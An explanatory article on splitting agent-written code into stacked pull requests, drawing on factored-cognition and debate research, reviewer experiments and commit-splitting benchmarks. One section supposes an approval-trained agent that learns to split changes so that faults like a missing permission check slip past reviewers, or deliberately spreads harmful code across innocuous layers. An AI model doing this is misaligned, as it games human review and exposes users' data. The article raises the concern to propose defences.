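AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, face a more general version of this problem. If an AI system produces work too large or difficult for a person to check, perhaps people can check it in small pieces. The research organisation Ought called the underlying idea *factored cognition*. In *Factored Cognition*, Ought asks whether difficult problems can be solved by combining small contributions from "individual agents who don't know the big picture".

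Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. Each copy has 100 assistants of its own, and so on. Ought wanted to know which tasks such a tree of helpers could and could not do. Five people reviewing one layer each are a very small tree of this kind, except that they judge work instead of producing it.

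Ought (2020) tested the judging version with film reviews. An expert read a Roger Ebert review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Other people then judged the argument one step at a time, without seeing the other steps. Ought counted the claim as true only if every step passed, much as a stack merges in full only if every layer has its approvals.

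This method separated some good arguments from bad ones, but the results depended heavily on how strictly Ought combined the judges' scores. With one setting, the judges accepted only one of 25 false claims but rejected 14 of 24 true ones. With another, they accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In eight of those nine cases, they didn't notice that evidence was missing. For example, one argument showed that a reviewer was pleased a film was spreading despite a ban in China, and that the film made political statements. But it didn't show that the reviewer was pleased about the political statements. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

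The missing permission check is a similar fault, because nothing in view is wrong and the reviewer has to notice an absence. The comparison has limits, though. The experiment was exploratory, with 49 arguments, and its judges could not read the film review, whereas a code reviewer can open the other layers and run the program.

The main objection to judging a whole by its parts is that the whole can be wrong even when nearly every part is right. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano studied debates before a human judge who can examine only a little of the argument. They found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. In their example, the dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048, a huge number known to be the product of smaller primes, has no prime factor below X and none above X, and so has none at all. At least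 one of the two claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. In a longer argument with many such steps, almost any step the judge checks will turn out to be correct.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it's small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. Code is often not that robust, since one missing check can expose every private list. But a stack of five layers is small enough for a determined person to read in full and consider all ten pairs of layers. The objection will matter more if agents begin to deliver work in hundreds of layers, because a reviewer who checked only a sample would learn little about the whole.

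Barnes and Christiano describe another problem that is more relevant to stacks of ordinary size. A debater can make a series of claims that are each correct but misleading together. Their solution is to also ask the judge whether the answers so far support the conclusion. In code review, this would mean making "do these layers work together?" a separate item that somebody has to approve.

### An agent rewarded for approval

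If a company trains an agent on how many of its layers reviewers approve, and how quickly, the training also rewards the agent for where it splits a change. Some of the resulting habits should be good. Reviewers dislike confusing layers, so the agent has reason to submit small ones with a clear purpose.

But a layer can also be easy to approve because the difficult question only comes up when two layers are read together. If `load_list` and `export_list` had arrived in one short diff, the reviewer would probably have asked where the permission check was, and the agent would have scored lower. Splitting them avoids that question but leaves the check missing. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, because training would reinforce whichever splits had won approval.

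Nobody seems to have reported an agent learning to choose its boundaries this way, but the general problem is familiar. Barnes and Christiano point out that where nobody can check the true answer, incentives are likely to favour one that sounds plausible to human supervisors. In an early case, people who were meant to reward a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball sometimes rewarded it when it was only in front of the ball. The concern about stacks is therefore plausible but still hypothetical. It also depends on how companies use approvals in training, which they seldom disclose.

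A company could reduce the incentive by scoring the agent on the finished change, including any repairs needed after merging, and not on how many layers are approved. It could also have someone else decide where to split a sample of changes, then compare the number of cross-layer faults found in those stacks with the number found in stacks the agent split itself.

An agent could also, in principle, deliberately hide something harmful by spreading it over several changes that each look harmless.

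### Reviewing and testing the whole stack

One remedy is to review the combined diff after reviewing the layers. Git can produce this diff by comparing the top branch with the trunk as it was before the first layer merged. In the model, if this final review finds a quarter of the cross-layer faults that the separate reviews missed, the share of cross-layer faults found rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Splitting then finds more faults than reviewing the unsplit change, unless every fault is a cross-layer fault.

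This comparison isn't quite fair, because the final review takes time that the reviewer of a single patch could have spent on a second look. It also requires someone to read the combined diff, which splitting was meant to avoid. In Devin's authentication example, the final reviewer would face all 47 files at once. Rahman and colleagues found that each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate held throughout, ten extra files would lower the odds by about 60%. Comments are a rough sign of attention, and files that received them were no less likely to need fixing later. Even so, a final reviewer who reads down a long alphabetical list is likely to tire before the end. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which reviewers were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last.

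A final review would work better if it concentrated on how the layers interact, since people have already checked each layer line by line. For each function that a lower layer adds, the reviewer can find every caller and check that it does what the function requires. In the wish-list stack, a search for `load_list` finds two callers, one with a permission check and one without. This takes a minute or two and doesn't require reading the rest of the 3,000 lines. Searching the code won't reveal a deletion step that nobody wrote, so the reviewer should also check the stack against the original request for missing parts.

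If layer 1 merges while the agent is still writing layer 4, the final review comes too late to stop layer 1. The permission fault becomes active only when layer 4 merges, so holding back that layer is enough to prevent it. But if a lower layer changes code already in use, the team should review the whole stack before merging any of it, which gives up some of the advantage of landing small changes early.

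Tests on the top layer need much less human attention, and they can exercise the storage code and the download together. The right test for the permission fault logs in as one customer, requests another's private list and checks that the request is refused. A broader version does this for every request that accepts a list number, including any added later. A test that logs in only as the list's owner would pass even if other customers could open the list.

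An agent that misunderstood who should check permissions may repeat the mistake in its tests. It would be safer for a person to state the rule before the agent writes the code ("only the owner may read a private list") and then check that the tests include an attempt to break it. This adds to the planning, but stating the rule in one sentence may help more than another careful reading of layer 4.

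A single patch can have the same tests, so the tests alone aren't a reason to split. But they can affect whether splitting is better, because they change which faults are left for reviewers to find. Suppose 40 of 100 faults are cross-layer, which is too many for splitting to be better at the invented rates above. If the tests catch half of those and none of the local faults, 20 of the remaining 80 faults are cross-layer, and at 25% splitting is better. If the tests catch both kinds equally well, the share stays at 40% and splitting is still worse.

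A final way to catch faults that cross layers is to have an AI reviewer read the whole stack while people review the individual layers. This seems promising because tracing every caller of every new function is tedious for a person but easy to give to a machine. Cognition says its reviewer, Devin Review, has a more focused context on each layer while still taking the rest of the stack into account. Cognition gives no figures on how many cross-layer faults Devin Review finds or how many false alarms it raises.

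Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite research in which AI assistance led reviewers to raise more minor issues but find no more serious defects. Here, a serious defect might be a missing permission check, and reviewers could overlook the one warning about it in a long list of minor complaints. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, found that language models struggled to write precise specifications for programs of two to five interacting functions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is better evidence of which part of the task is hard than of what a current reviewer would miss.

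Whether the reviewer gets the code or only summaries of it may also matter. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) describes a system in which language models check code for memory faults using plain-language summaries of its parts. In provisional results from one set of 1,711 cases, this method cut Sonnet 4.6's wrong verdicts from 153 to 96 but raised those of a smaller Qwen model from 107 to 168. The paper warns that if a summary omits a condition, later reasoning can make the error worse. A summary of layer 1 might, for example, leave out the condition that callers must check permissions. A current model can read a few thousand lines in full, so a team should give it the code as well as the pull request descriptions.

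The AI reviewer should preferably be a different model from the one that wrote the stack, since two copies of the same model may make the same wrong assumption. It could list what each layer assumes about the others and the line that satisfies each assumption, so that a person only has to check the assumptions with no such line. For the wish-list stack, the reviewer would report that `export_list` calls `load_list` and that it found no permission check. A team can test whether its reviewer reports a missing check by removing one from an old stack and running the reviewer on it.

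## Controlled experiments with people reviewing split changes

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of splitting better than adoption figures can, because researchers randomly assign who reviews the split version. The few experiments described here suggest that people understand a change better when someone has sorted it into parts, and that they find more faults in small changes than in large ones. But the experiment closest to testing a stack found no increase in faults caught.

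### One pull request or two

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues asked 28 people to review a change to JPacman, a Java version of an arcade game, written in about 3,000 lines of code. Twelve were professional developers, six were doctoral students and ten were master's students. The change implemented the behaviour of one of the player's enemies and moved a method found in all the enemy classes into their parent class. It covered about 100 lines in seven files, and the researchers had planted three faults in it.

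Half the participants got the whole change in one pull request, and the other half got it split into two, one for each purpose. The researchers assigned people at random while balancing the groups for experience and knowledge of the game. Everyone first programmed three small features in the game so its code would not be completely new to them. They then reviewed the change on GitHub at their own pace and could open any other file in the project.

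| Measure | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found (total) | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms (total) | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements (total) | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time (seconds) | 831 | 759 | 0.66 |
| Median time to the first fault found (seconds) | 304 | 297 | 0.79 |
| Median further time to the second (seconds) | 222 | 375 | 0.17 |

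The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if splitting had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

The 14 reviewers of the single pull request found 48% of the 42 faults they could have found (three each), and the 14 reviewers of the split changes found 40%. The groups were too small for this difference to show that splitting makes reviewers worse. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 55% fewer faults found with splitting to about 25% more, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement or serious harm.

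Only the difference in false alarms is statistically significant, and the evidence for it is fairly weak. When researchers compare several outcomes, one may pass the significance threshold by luck, and di Biase and colleagues chose not to correct for this. Correcting for just the three kinds of comment would lower the threshold to about 0.017, below the p-value of 0.03. Also, one researcher decided which comments were false alarms and which were suggestions. The two kinds total 13 for the single pull request and 20 for the pair, so the result depends on how that researcher sorted them.

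Screen recordings suggest a plausible reason for the difference, though. Reviewers of the split version seem to have done more *context-seeking*, which means opening the files that a change calls or refers to. One reviewer of the single pull request complained that only one class used a certain method, but opening other enemy classes would have shown that they used it too. In di Biase and colleagues' breakdown, reviewers looked for context before identifying 13 of the 17 faults found in the split version, compared with 12 of the 20 found in the single pull request. Three of the six false alarms in the single pull request came from people who worked out what the change was for and then judged it without looking further.

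This is encouraging for stacks, because a reviewer has to open another file to discover that `load_list` leaves permission checks to its callers. But splitting also removes some context from each diff, and the reviewers may only have been looking up what was missing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Reviewers of the split version took longer to find a second fault after finding their first. Di Biase and colleagues think this is because the reviewers had to close one pull request and then understand the other. These times come from only six people in each group, so the delay may be due to chance. If it is real, a reviewer who reads a whole stack of five layers would face it four times, once at each switch between layers.

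Both groups understood the purpose of the change about equally well, but reviewers who got two pull requests rated the change as better structured, and some who got the single pull request asked for it to be split. People can therefore prefer split changes without finding more faults in them, and this may be true of developers who praise stacks.

The experiment's conclusion lists "more suggested improvements" as an effect of splitting, although the p-value was 0.4 and the number of suggestions varied a lot between reviewers. The results don't support claims that splitting improves fault detection or understanding. They also don't support a claim that reviewers of split changes need less context, since those reviewers looked for more context.

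### Changes that mix unrelated work

Tao and Kim (2015), in *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, got a clearer result, but they measured understanding rather than the number of faults found. They took 12 real changes from open-source Java projects, each of which mixed several issues. A program divided each change into groups of related lines, which Tao and Kim call slices. Eighteen computer science students reviewed the changes and answered questions about what each one did. Half the students reviewed the first six changes slice by slice and the last six file by file, and the other half did the reverse, so the two methods could be compared on every change.

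The students' average score rose from 7.94 with files to 9.40 with slices (p = 0.01), but they also took longer (40.6 minutes instead of 35.9). Tao and Kim conclude that slices don't affect review time, but they tested only for a decrease, not an increase. The score per minute rose by only about 5%, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

The questions may also have favoured slices. One told students that a change contained a repeated pattern, then asked them to explain the pattern and point out any lines that didn't fit it. If the program has already separated those lines from the pattern, it has done part of the students' work. The experiment also used only good splits. The program had divided 78 changes, and Tao and Kim chose only from the 54 that it had divided exactly as human evaluators did. They left the effect of bad splits for a later study.

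One of the 12 changes contained a real fault. A programmer working on the build tool Ant had renamed a method's parameter from `force` to `forceOverwrite`, but the line below still used the old name, so the value passed to the method had no effect. The tests didn't detect this, and the programmer fixed it in a later revision. Tao and Kim's program put these lines in a slice separate from the main change, where the mismatch is much easier to see. Tao and Kim don't report how many students noticed the fault.

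*Helping developers help themselves* (Barnett, Bird and colleagues, 2015) describes ClusterChanges, a similar program that Microsoft researchers built. According to Colyer's (2015) blog post about the paper, the researchers ran it on 1,000 changes that developers had submitted for review while working on Microsoft Office 2013. Nearly 42% of these contained more than one substantial part. The researchers then showed 20 developers how the program had split the developers' own changes, and 16 said the split was correct and complete.

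Most of the developers agreed with the program, but we can't tell from this whether anyone reviewed the split changes better. *Decomposing composite changes for code review and regression test* (2019) also leaves this question open. It reports that engineers at PayPal found another splitting program helpful for understanding and validating changes.

A bigger difficulty in applying this work to stacks is that both Tao and Kim's program and ClusterChanges keep lines together if one depends on the other, while a stack often separates them. If an agent's patch added `load_list` and `export_list`, ClusterChanges would put them in the same part because one calls the other. The results are therefore most relevant when an agent adds unrelated clean-up to a new feature, where independent pull requests would do. They are much less relevant to deciding whether to separate a database table from the interface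 built on it.

### Small changes and swapped arguments

Baum and colleagues tested the effect of size using a small change that showed 31 lines of code and two larger ones that showed 233 and 490. Participants found 59% of all the faults in the small change and 35% of those in the larger ones. Because the changes contained different faults, the researchers also compared a single type, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. For example, a function that moves a column might expect the old position first but receive the new one first.

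In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants found the swapped values. The 490-line change contained two faults of this type. Of the 25 people who reviewed it straight after the small one, nine found the first fault and eight found the second. Among the remaining 25, who reviewed it last, the counts were ten and eight, so tiredness probably doesn't explain much of the difference in detection rates between the small and large changes.

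A reviewer has to compare the call with the function's definition to notice swapped values, so this result supports small layers that include both. We can't infer from it what happens when a stack separates them, because participants couldn't open any code outside the change under review.

It's also unclear why the small change was easier. Participants spent an average of 8.5 minutes on its 31 lines, or about 16 seconds a line, although some of that time was presumably spent getting used to the task. They spent about three seconds a line on the 490-line change. Baum and colleagues can't say whether the larger change overloaded participants or whether participants put less effort into it.

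This matters for a team considering stacks. If small changes are easier to hold in mind, splitting should help without taking more time. But if reviewers do better only because they spend longer on each line, splitting helps only if they keep up that pace. At 16 seconds a line, the 490-line change would take more than two hours to review. A 3,000-line patch from an agent would take more than 13 hours, which few reviewers could spare even if the patch were split well.

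Baum and colleagues also varied the order in which participants saw the parts of the larger changes. In one comparison, reviewers found a median of 8.7 faults an hour when related parts were close together and 5.5 when they were scattered. That comparison had only 18 people, so the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11), and the other comparisons were no more conclusive. Of all 50 participants, 26 thought the change in the worse order was more complicated, and 13 thought the other change was. Putting the layers of a stack in a sensible order probably does no harm, but this experiment doesn't show that it helps reviewers find faults.

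### Files that come last

Reviewers often follow the order in which a website lists the files. Bacchelli (2022) cites research in which reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one in the list. If their attention fades as they go down the list, splitting a long list into several short ones might help.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers pay less attention to files at the end of the list. They gave 106 participants a change with five short Java files and planted one fault in the first file and another in the last, reversing the positions for some participants. One fault left customers at membership level 2 out of a discount rule. The other was a missing `break` instruction, which let the program go on to apply a second shipping rate.

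| Fault | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

Position made a significant difference only for the discount rule, but the difference for the missing `break` was in the same direction. Of the 50 people who found exactly one of the two faults, 34 found the one in the first file. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of participants thought the position of a fault hadn't affected whether they found it, so reviewers may not notice their attention fading.

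Rahman and colleagues cite this experiment for their figure of 64%, but they misreport the result. Fregnan and colleagues found that the *odds* of detection (the number of people who found a fault divided by the number who missed it) were 64% lower in the last file, and only for the discount rule. In Rahman and colleagues' own records, the share of files that later needed a bug fix rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. This effect is much smaller, although their broad measure of faults may hide a larger one.

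If an agent's 50-file change is split into five stacked layers of ten files, each its own pull request, five files come first instead of one, and none comes later than tenth. This should help if reviewers' attention recovers with each new pull request. But if one person reads all five layers in a sitting, their attention may keep fading, leaving the least for the top layer. In Cognition's example of a stack made by Devin, that layer contains the test suite. Reviewers can guard against this by taking breaks between layers. A team can also give the layers to different people, but then fewer people will have read the whole change.

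### From small experiments to agents' stacks

None of these experiments used agent-written code or a real stack. GitHub's product-search example has 1,721 changed lines, about 17 times as many as the change to the arcade game, and splitting could have quite a different effect at that size. A reviewer can keep most of a 100-line change in mind, so splitting it can't make it much easier to follow. Splitting 1,721 lines might help far more, but it would also produce more layers, and so more boundaries where reviewers could miss faults.

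The experiments also left out the most worrying faults in a stack, which are those that depend on more than one diff. Fregnan and colleagues deliberately left no connection between the two faulty files. Di Biase and colleagues don't describe any of their three faults as depending on both pull requests, and the same person reviewed both. These conditions should favour splitting, but Di Biase and colleagues' reviewers found no more faults in the split version than in the unsplit one.

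Finally, the researchers made sure that the splits were sensible, but an agent's splits may not be. *D-Diff* (Muto, Ueno and Hayashi, 2026) asked eight people to correct the boundary between two consecutive commits that changed the same file. They took a median of 530 seconds with an ordinary code editor and 230 seconds with a tool designed for the purpose, with no significant difference in accuracy. Even the faster time is nearly four minutes for one boundary in one file, while di Biase and colleagues' participants typically took 13 or 14 minutes to review their whole change. Someone who has to correct several boundaries in an agent's stack could easily spend more time doing so than they save by reviewing small layers.

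## Benchmarks of agents splitting a finished change

In the experiments with human reviewers, researchers made or checked every split. An agent delivering a finished patch as a stack has to split it itself, and benchmarks can test how well it does this on hundreds of changes. The two most relevant benchmarks, by Lin and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, appeared in 2026. They suggest that agents seldom produce pieces that Git can't apply. More often, a split leaves the code broken partway through the stack or groups the changes quite differently from how the original developers did.

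### The task

The agent starts with the code from before the patch, *V*₀, and the hunks that turn it into the finished code. It has to put every hunk into exactly one group and then order the groups. Applying the *k* groups one after another to *V*₀ gives the versions *V*₁, *V*₂, …, *V*ₖ. The last version, *V*ₖ, must be identical to the finished code, so the agent can't fix any bugs it notices along the way.

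There are five ways to group three hunks, but about 475 trillion ways to group 21, the median in one set of patches that Jiang and colleagues used. These counts ignore the order of the groups. The agent can't try every grouping, so it has to judge which hunks belong together.

Researchers can test whether the pieces apply in order and add up to the original patch, whether every intermediate version runs, and whether the grouping makes sense. An agent can pass the first two tests by leaving the whole patch in one piece, which doesn't help a reviewer. It can also sort the hunks correctly by purpose but produce intermediate versions that don't run.

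### Two edits that have to stay together

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a patch of three edits. Edit A changes how much detail a program writes to its log. Edits B and C switch the program's default backend from one called `local` to one called `sqlite`. In simplified form, the code for the switch looks like this:

```python
# Edit B: the available backends
BACKENDS = {"local": ...}       # before
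BACKENDS = {"sqlite": ...}      # after

# Edit C: the default choice
DEFAULT_BACKEND = "local"       # before
DEFAULT_BACKEND = "sqlite"      # after

# This line runs as soon as another file loads bootstrap.py
backend = BACKENDS[DEFAULT_BACKEND]
```

Suppose the agent makes each edit a separate commit, in the order A, B, C.

| Edits applied | Available backend | Default | Does `bootstrap.py` load? |
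|---|---|---|---|
| None | `local` | `local` | Yes |
| A | `local` | `local` | Yes |
| A, B | `sqlite` | `local` | No |
| A, B, C | `sqlite` | `sqlite` | Yes |

After B, the program looks up `local` in a dictionary that contains only `sqlite`, and Python raises a `KeyError`. Any test that loads `bootstrap.py` fails before it starts. Swapping B and C doesn't help, because the program then looks up `sqlite` while the dictionary still contains only `local`. Putting B and C in one commit and leaving A in its own fixes the problem. Git doesn't warn about either failure, because it compares text and never runs the program.

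An agent could also split edit B in two, adding `sqlite` to the dictionary before switching the default and removing `local` afterward. Every version would load. Programmers do this when they have to change a live system gradually, but here it would give the reviewer three steps to read instead of one simple switch.

### How closely agents match developers' commits

Lin and colleagues published AtomicCommitBench in July 2026. It contains 800 episodes from ten mature Python projects, each a run of consecutive commits that one developer made within 48 hours. The researchers squash the commits into one patch and ask an agent to divide its hunks into a reviewable sequence of commits. The agent has up to 50 turns, in which it can read the code and run analysis commands, and it must decide how many commits to make. The researchers also check that it hasn't looked up the answer in the project's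 history.

Their first measure is whether the pieces apply in order. The second, the adjusted Rand index (ARI), compares the agent's grouping of hunks with the developer's. It measures how often, across all pairs of hunks, the two groupings agree on whether a pair belongs together, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than random ones would.

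A single misplaced hunk lowers the index sharply when the patch is small. If a developer made two commits of three hunks each and the agent puts one hunk in the wrong commit, the agent scores 0.32. With two commits of five hunks each, the same mistake gives a score of 0.60. A score of 0.46 therefore doesn't mean that the agent put 46% of the hunks in the right commit.

The third measure shows whether someone could undo one part of the change without disturbing the rest. The researchers take the finished code, reverse one of the agent's commits at a time, and run the tests that the developer had modified. A high score means the failures are mostly confined to particular commits. They could compare all the agents on this measure in only 151 episodes.

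Every method except random grouping scored at least 0.988 out of 1 for producing diffs that apply in order, but these methods' agreement with the developers ranged from only 0.03 to 0.46.

| Who or what split the patch | Agreement with developers (ARI) | Complete answers, out of 800 | Containment of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, run in Codex | 0.459 | 798 | 0.917 |
| GLM-5, run in Claude Code | 0.425 | 712 | 0.871 |
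| MiniMax, run in Claude Code | 0.306 | 652 | 0.827 |
| Kimi, run in Claude Code | 0.288 | 550 | 0.780 |
| A rule: one commit per file | 0.340 | – | – |
| The developers themselves | – | – | 0.922 |

Making one commit per file, without considering what the code does, beat two of the four agents, so file boundaries are evidently a good guide to how developers divide their work. Another simple rule, which groups hunks that depend on one another, did poorly. This suggests that the dependency-based splitting programs from the earlier experiments with reviewers may produce splits that look little like the commits a developer would have made, even though people who saw those splits often found them sensible.

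Lin and colleagues' statistics support a gap between the top two agents and the bottom two, but not a ranking within each pair. MiniMax's figures look wrong, because its average of 0.306 is at the very bottom of its published 95% interval, 0.31 to 0.37, rather than near the middle. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the program that runs it, since only GPT-5.4 ran in Codex. Each agent attempted each episode once.

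How often an agent gives a complete answer may matter more to a team than its grouping score. Kimi left out hunks or assigned them twice in 250 of the 800 episodes. Before scoring, the researchers added missing hunks to a final commit and deleted duplicates, so the scores are somewhat generous. An agent that left out hunks on a real stack could drop part of a feature, which is another reason to compare the top of the stack with the original patch.

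On containment, GPT-5.4 came very close to the developers' own commits. This is encouraging, but an agent can also score well by not splitting the patch at all, since every failure is then confined to the single commit. A good containment score should therefore count in an agent's favour only when its grouping score is good too.

All of these models have since been superseded, and current ones may well do better. Difficulty will probably still matter, though, and the patches that people most want agents to split are large. On the hardest episodes, which had more commits and larger diffs, GPT-5.4 still scored 0.414 but Kimi fell to 0.120.

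### Why artificial patches are too easy

Earlier researchers often tested splitting programs on patches they had made by combining unrelated commits. This gives a clear reference answer, but Lin and colleagues show that it makes the task much easier. They built artificial patches with the same number of commits as the real ones, taking each commit from a different episode. They gave a simple splitting program the number of groups to make, and it scored 0.333 higher on the artificial patches than on the real ones.

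Artificial patches that combine commits from different episodes of work are easy to split, because those commits usually change different files and use different names. When a developer fixes a bug, tidies the function next to it and adds a test, the three commits share files and names. An agent's changes for a single feature overlap in much the same way, so high scores on artificial patches are weak evidence that an agent can split its own work.

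The real episodes come from public projects, so the models might have seen the original commits in training. Lin and colleagues checked this by comparing scores on episodes from before and after each model's stated training cut-off. All four agents scored higher on the later episodes, GPT-5.4 by 0.163, so memorization probably doesn't explain the results.

### Hunks that end up in the wrong place

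Lin and colleagues read through the agents' work and found two recurring errors. In *same-file lumping*, the agent groups unrelated hunks because they are in the same file. In what they call *support-hunk drift*, the agent groups a supporting edit, such as a test or a small helper function, with the nearest text instead of the change it supports.

One example combines a fix for a timeout bug, a refactoring of the code that reads options, and administrative changes for a new release. The file `session.py` contains hunks from both the fix and the refactoring, while the rest of the fix is in other files, including a test. Splitting by file therefore groups part of the fix with the refactoring and separates it from its test. An agent that relies too much on how close hunks are to each other can make the same mistakes.

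In a stack, either error sends code to the wrong reviewer. If the test for downloading a wish list ends up in the layer that adds the wish-list page, the reviewer of that layer sees a test for a feature that doesn't exist yet. The reviewer of the download feature finds no test, and may ask for one or assume that tests are coming in a later layer.

Lin and colleagues gave the agents a tool that lists dependencies between hunks and warns when hunks in the same file seem to serve different purposes. MiniMax's score rose from 0.306 to 0.381 and Kimi's from 0.288 to 0.337. The two stronger agents showed no measurable gain, perhaps because they were already working out the same information. Someone checking a split by hand could look for the same clues, first in files whose several hunks all went into one layer and then in the tests.

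### RucTangle

AtomicCommitBench checks that the pieces apply, but not that the code runs after each one. Jiang and colleagues made this a requirement of RucTangle, a splitting method they released in October 2026. An agent proposes the split, and a program tests it and sends back the errors:

1. The agent reads the patch and the surrounding code, then proposes an ordered list of commits with a message for each. If one edit serves several purposes, as when a new file contains several features, the agent can cut it into smaller edits.
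2. The program checks that every edit is in exactly one commit. It applies the commits in order and checks after each one that Python's test tool, pytest, can find and load the project's tests.
3. If a version fails, the program tries a different order. This is enough when, for example, a commit uses a file that a later commit adds.
4. If reordering fails, the agent gets the plan back with the error message and can regroup, reorder or cut the edits again. It gets up to two such sessions.
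5. If a version still fails, the program merges the commit that produced it with the next one, and continues merging until the code loads.

In the backend example, the check fails after edits A and B, and reordering can't fix it. The error message includes the name of the missing backend, so the agent has a good chance of seeing that B and C belong together. If it doesn't, the program merges B with C, with the same result. Merging keeps the code running, but it can remove sensible boundaries between commits. If the agent had proposed the order B, A, C and never corrected it, the program would first merge B with A. The code still wouldn't load, so the program would then add C, putting the unrelated logging edit in the same commit as the switch.

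Jiang and colleagues tested RucTangle on 131 patches that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 100 Python projects in another benchmark, SWE-CI. In SWE-CI, agents develop an old version of a project until it passes the tests of a later one. The median patch changed seven files. RucTangle and the two other methods that use language models, Armchr and Atomizer, split the patches with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper model than Opus. Armchr also relies on the structure of the code and its dependencies, while Atomizer has several agents infer the purpose of each change.

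| Method | Average commits per patch | Patches reproduced exactly, out of 131 | Histories that run after every commit | Tests that temporarily fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One commit per file | 11.18 | 131 | 72.5% | 20.9% |
| One commit per hunk | 29.71 | 131 | 62.6% | 32.4% |
| Armchr | 6.54 | 126 | 79.4% | 16.4% |
| Atomizer | 7.52 | 126 | 73.8% | 20.7% |
| RucTangle | 8.64 | 131 | 100% | 1.7% |

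The percentages of histories that run after every commit cover only the patches that the method reproduced. In more than a quarter of these histories, splitting by file left at least one version that wouldn't load, even though it matched developers' own splits fairly well in AtomicCommitBench. A team that uses an untested split can therefore expect a broken layer fairly often.

RucTangle's method guarantees its 100%. As a last resort, the program merges everything into one commit, which is the original patch and loads as long as the finished code does. Any of the other methods could reach 100% by adding the same last step. The number of commits is more informative. RucTangle produced a median of eight, and only 0.8% of its histories (one patch) ended up as a single commit. So most patches can be split into several commits without breaking the code, provided that a program checks the commits.

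The other methods were at some disadvantage. None was given the errors and another attempt. Splitting by file, splitting by hunk and Atomizer all produce unordered groups, so Jiang and colleagues had to order them. They also had to adapt Atomizer to Python. These additions may have caused some of the broken versions.

### Code that runs but doesn't work

The last column of the table counts tests that pass on the finished code but go from passing to failing at an intermediate step. RucTangle's average of 1.7% is surprisingly low, given that the method checks only whether tests load, not whether they pass. Presumably an agent that keeps dependent edits together so that tests load also avoids many other faults.

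Still, a single failing test can block a merge, and in a project with 1,000 tests, 1.7% is 17 tests. The average also doesn't show whether the failures are spread across many histories or concentrated in a few. It leaves out new tests added before the code they test, because it counts only tests that go from passing to failing and these fail from the start. A team should run the full test suite on each layer and send any failures back to the agent, as RucTangle does with loading errors.

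Loading is an especially weak check in Python, which doesn't run a function's body until the function is called. If the download feature from the wish-list stack calls `storage.load_list`, but a later layer adds `load_list`, the code loads without an error and fails only when a customer asks for a download.

An intermediate version can pass every test and still be dangerous. If an agent puts the wish-list page in one layer and its permission check in the next, the page works but shows private lists to anyone until the second layer merges, which might not happen. Every measure in both benchmarks could miss this, so someone has to check whether each layer would be safe to leave in use without the layers after it.

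Jiang and colleagues also measured how evenly the new behaviour was spread across commits. They credited each newly passing test to the commit that finally made it pass. On average, the largest commit in a RucTangle history accounted for 55% of these tests, compared with 61% to 74% for the other methods. A stack of eight layers may therefore still have one layer that adds more than half of the new behaviour, and splitting the change may help its reviewer less than the number of layers suggests.

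### What splitting costs

RucTangle took an average of 276 seconds per patch, including the checks and revisions. That is about three quarters of Armchr's time and less than a fifth of Atomizer's, which was almost 26 minutes. In RucTangle, the model wrote about 11,900 tokens (pieces of words) per patch, compared with 11,700 for Armchr and 46,000 for Atomizer. These token counts don't include the code that the model read.

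Waiting for the check is probably worthwhile if it saves a reviewer from correcting even one or two boundaries. Participants in Muto and colleagues' study took nearly four minutes to correct a single boundary, even with a tool built for the task.

The overhead may rise for bigger patches. Patches in this experiment had a median of 350 added lines and 26 deleted lines, far fewer than in GitHub's and Devin's examples. A larger project also takes longer to test after each commit. But eight commits for fewer than 400 lines is more than most teams would want in a stack. An agent could put several of these commits in each layer, so fewer versions would have to run.

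### No single correct split

The original developer's commits are only one reasonable way to divide a patch, and perhaps not the best one, since developers sometimes commit just because they are taking a break. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared the agents with one another. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 agreed with each other more (0.591) than either did with the developers. Kimi and MiniMax also agreed more with every other agent than with the developers. We can't tell from the scores whether the agents share a sensible way of organising a change that the developers didn't follow, or the same bad habits.

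People disagree about this kind of judgement too. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, had four people label every changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. The labels included bug fix, refactoring, test and documentation. For 14.3% of the changed lines in production code, fewer than three of the four agreed. Most of these disagreements were about whether a line was part of the bug fix. Dividing a whole feature into layers involves more choices, so it isn't realistic to expect an agent to match a developer's split exactly.

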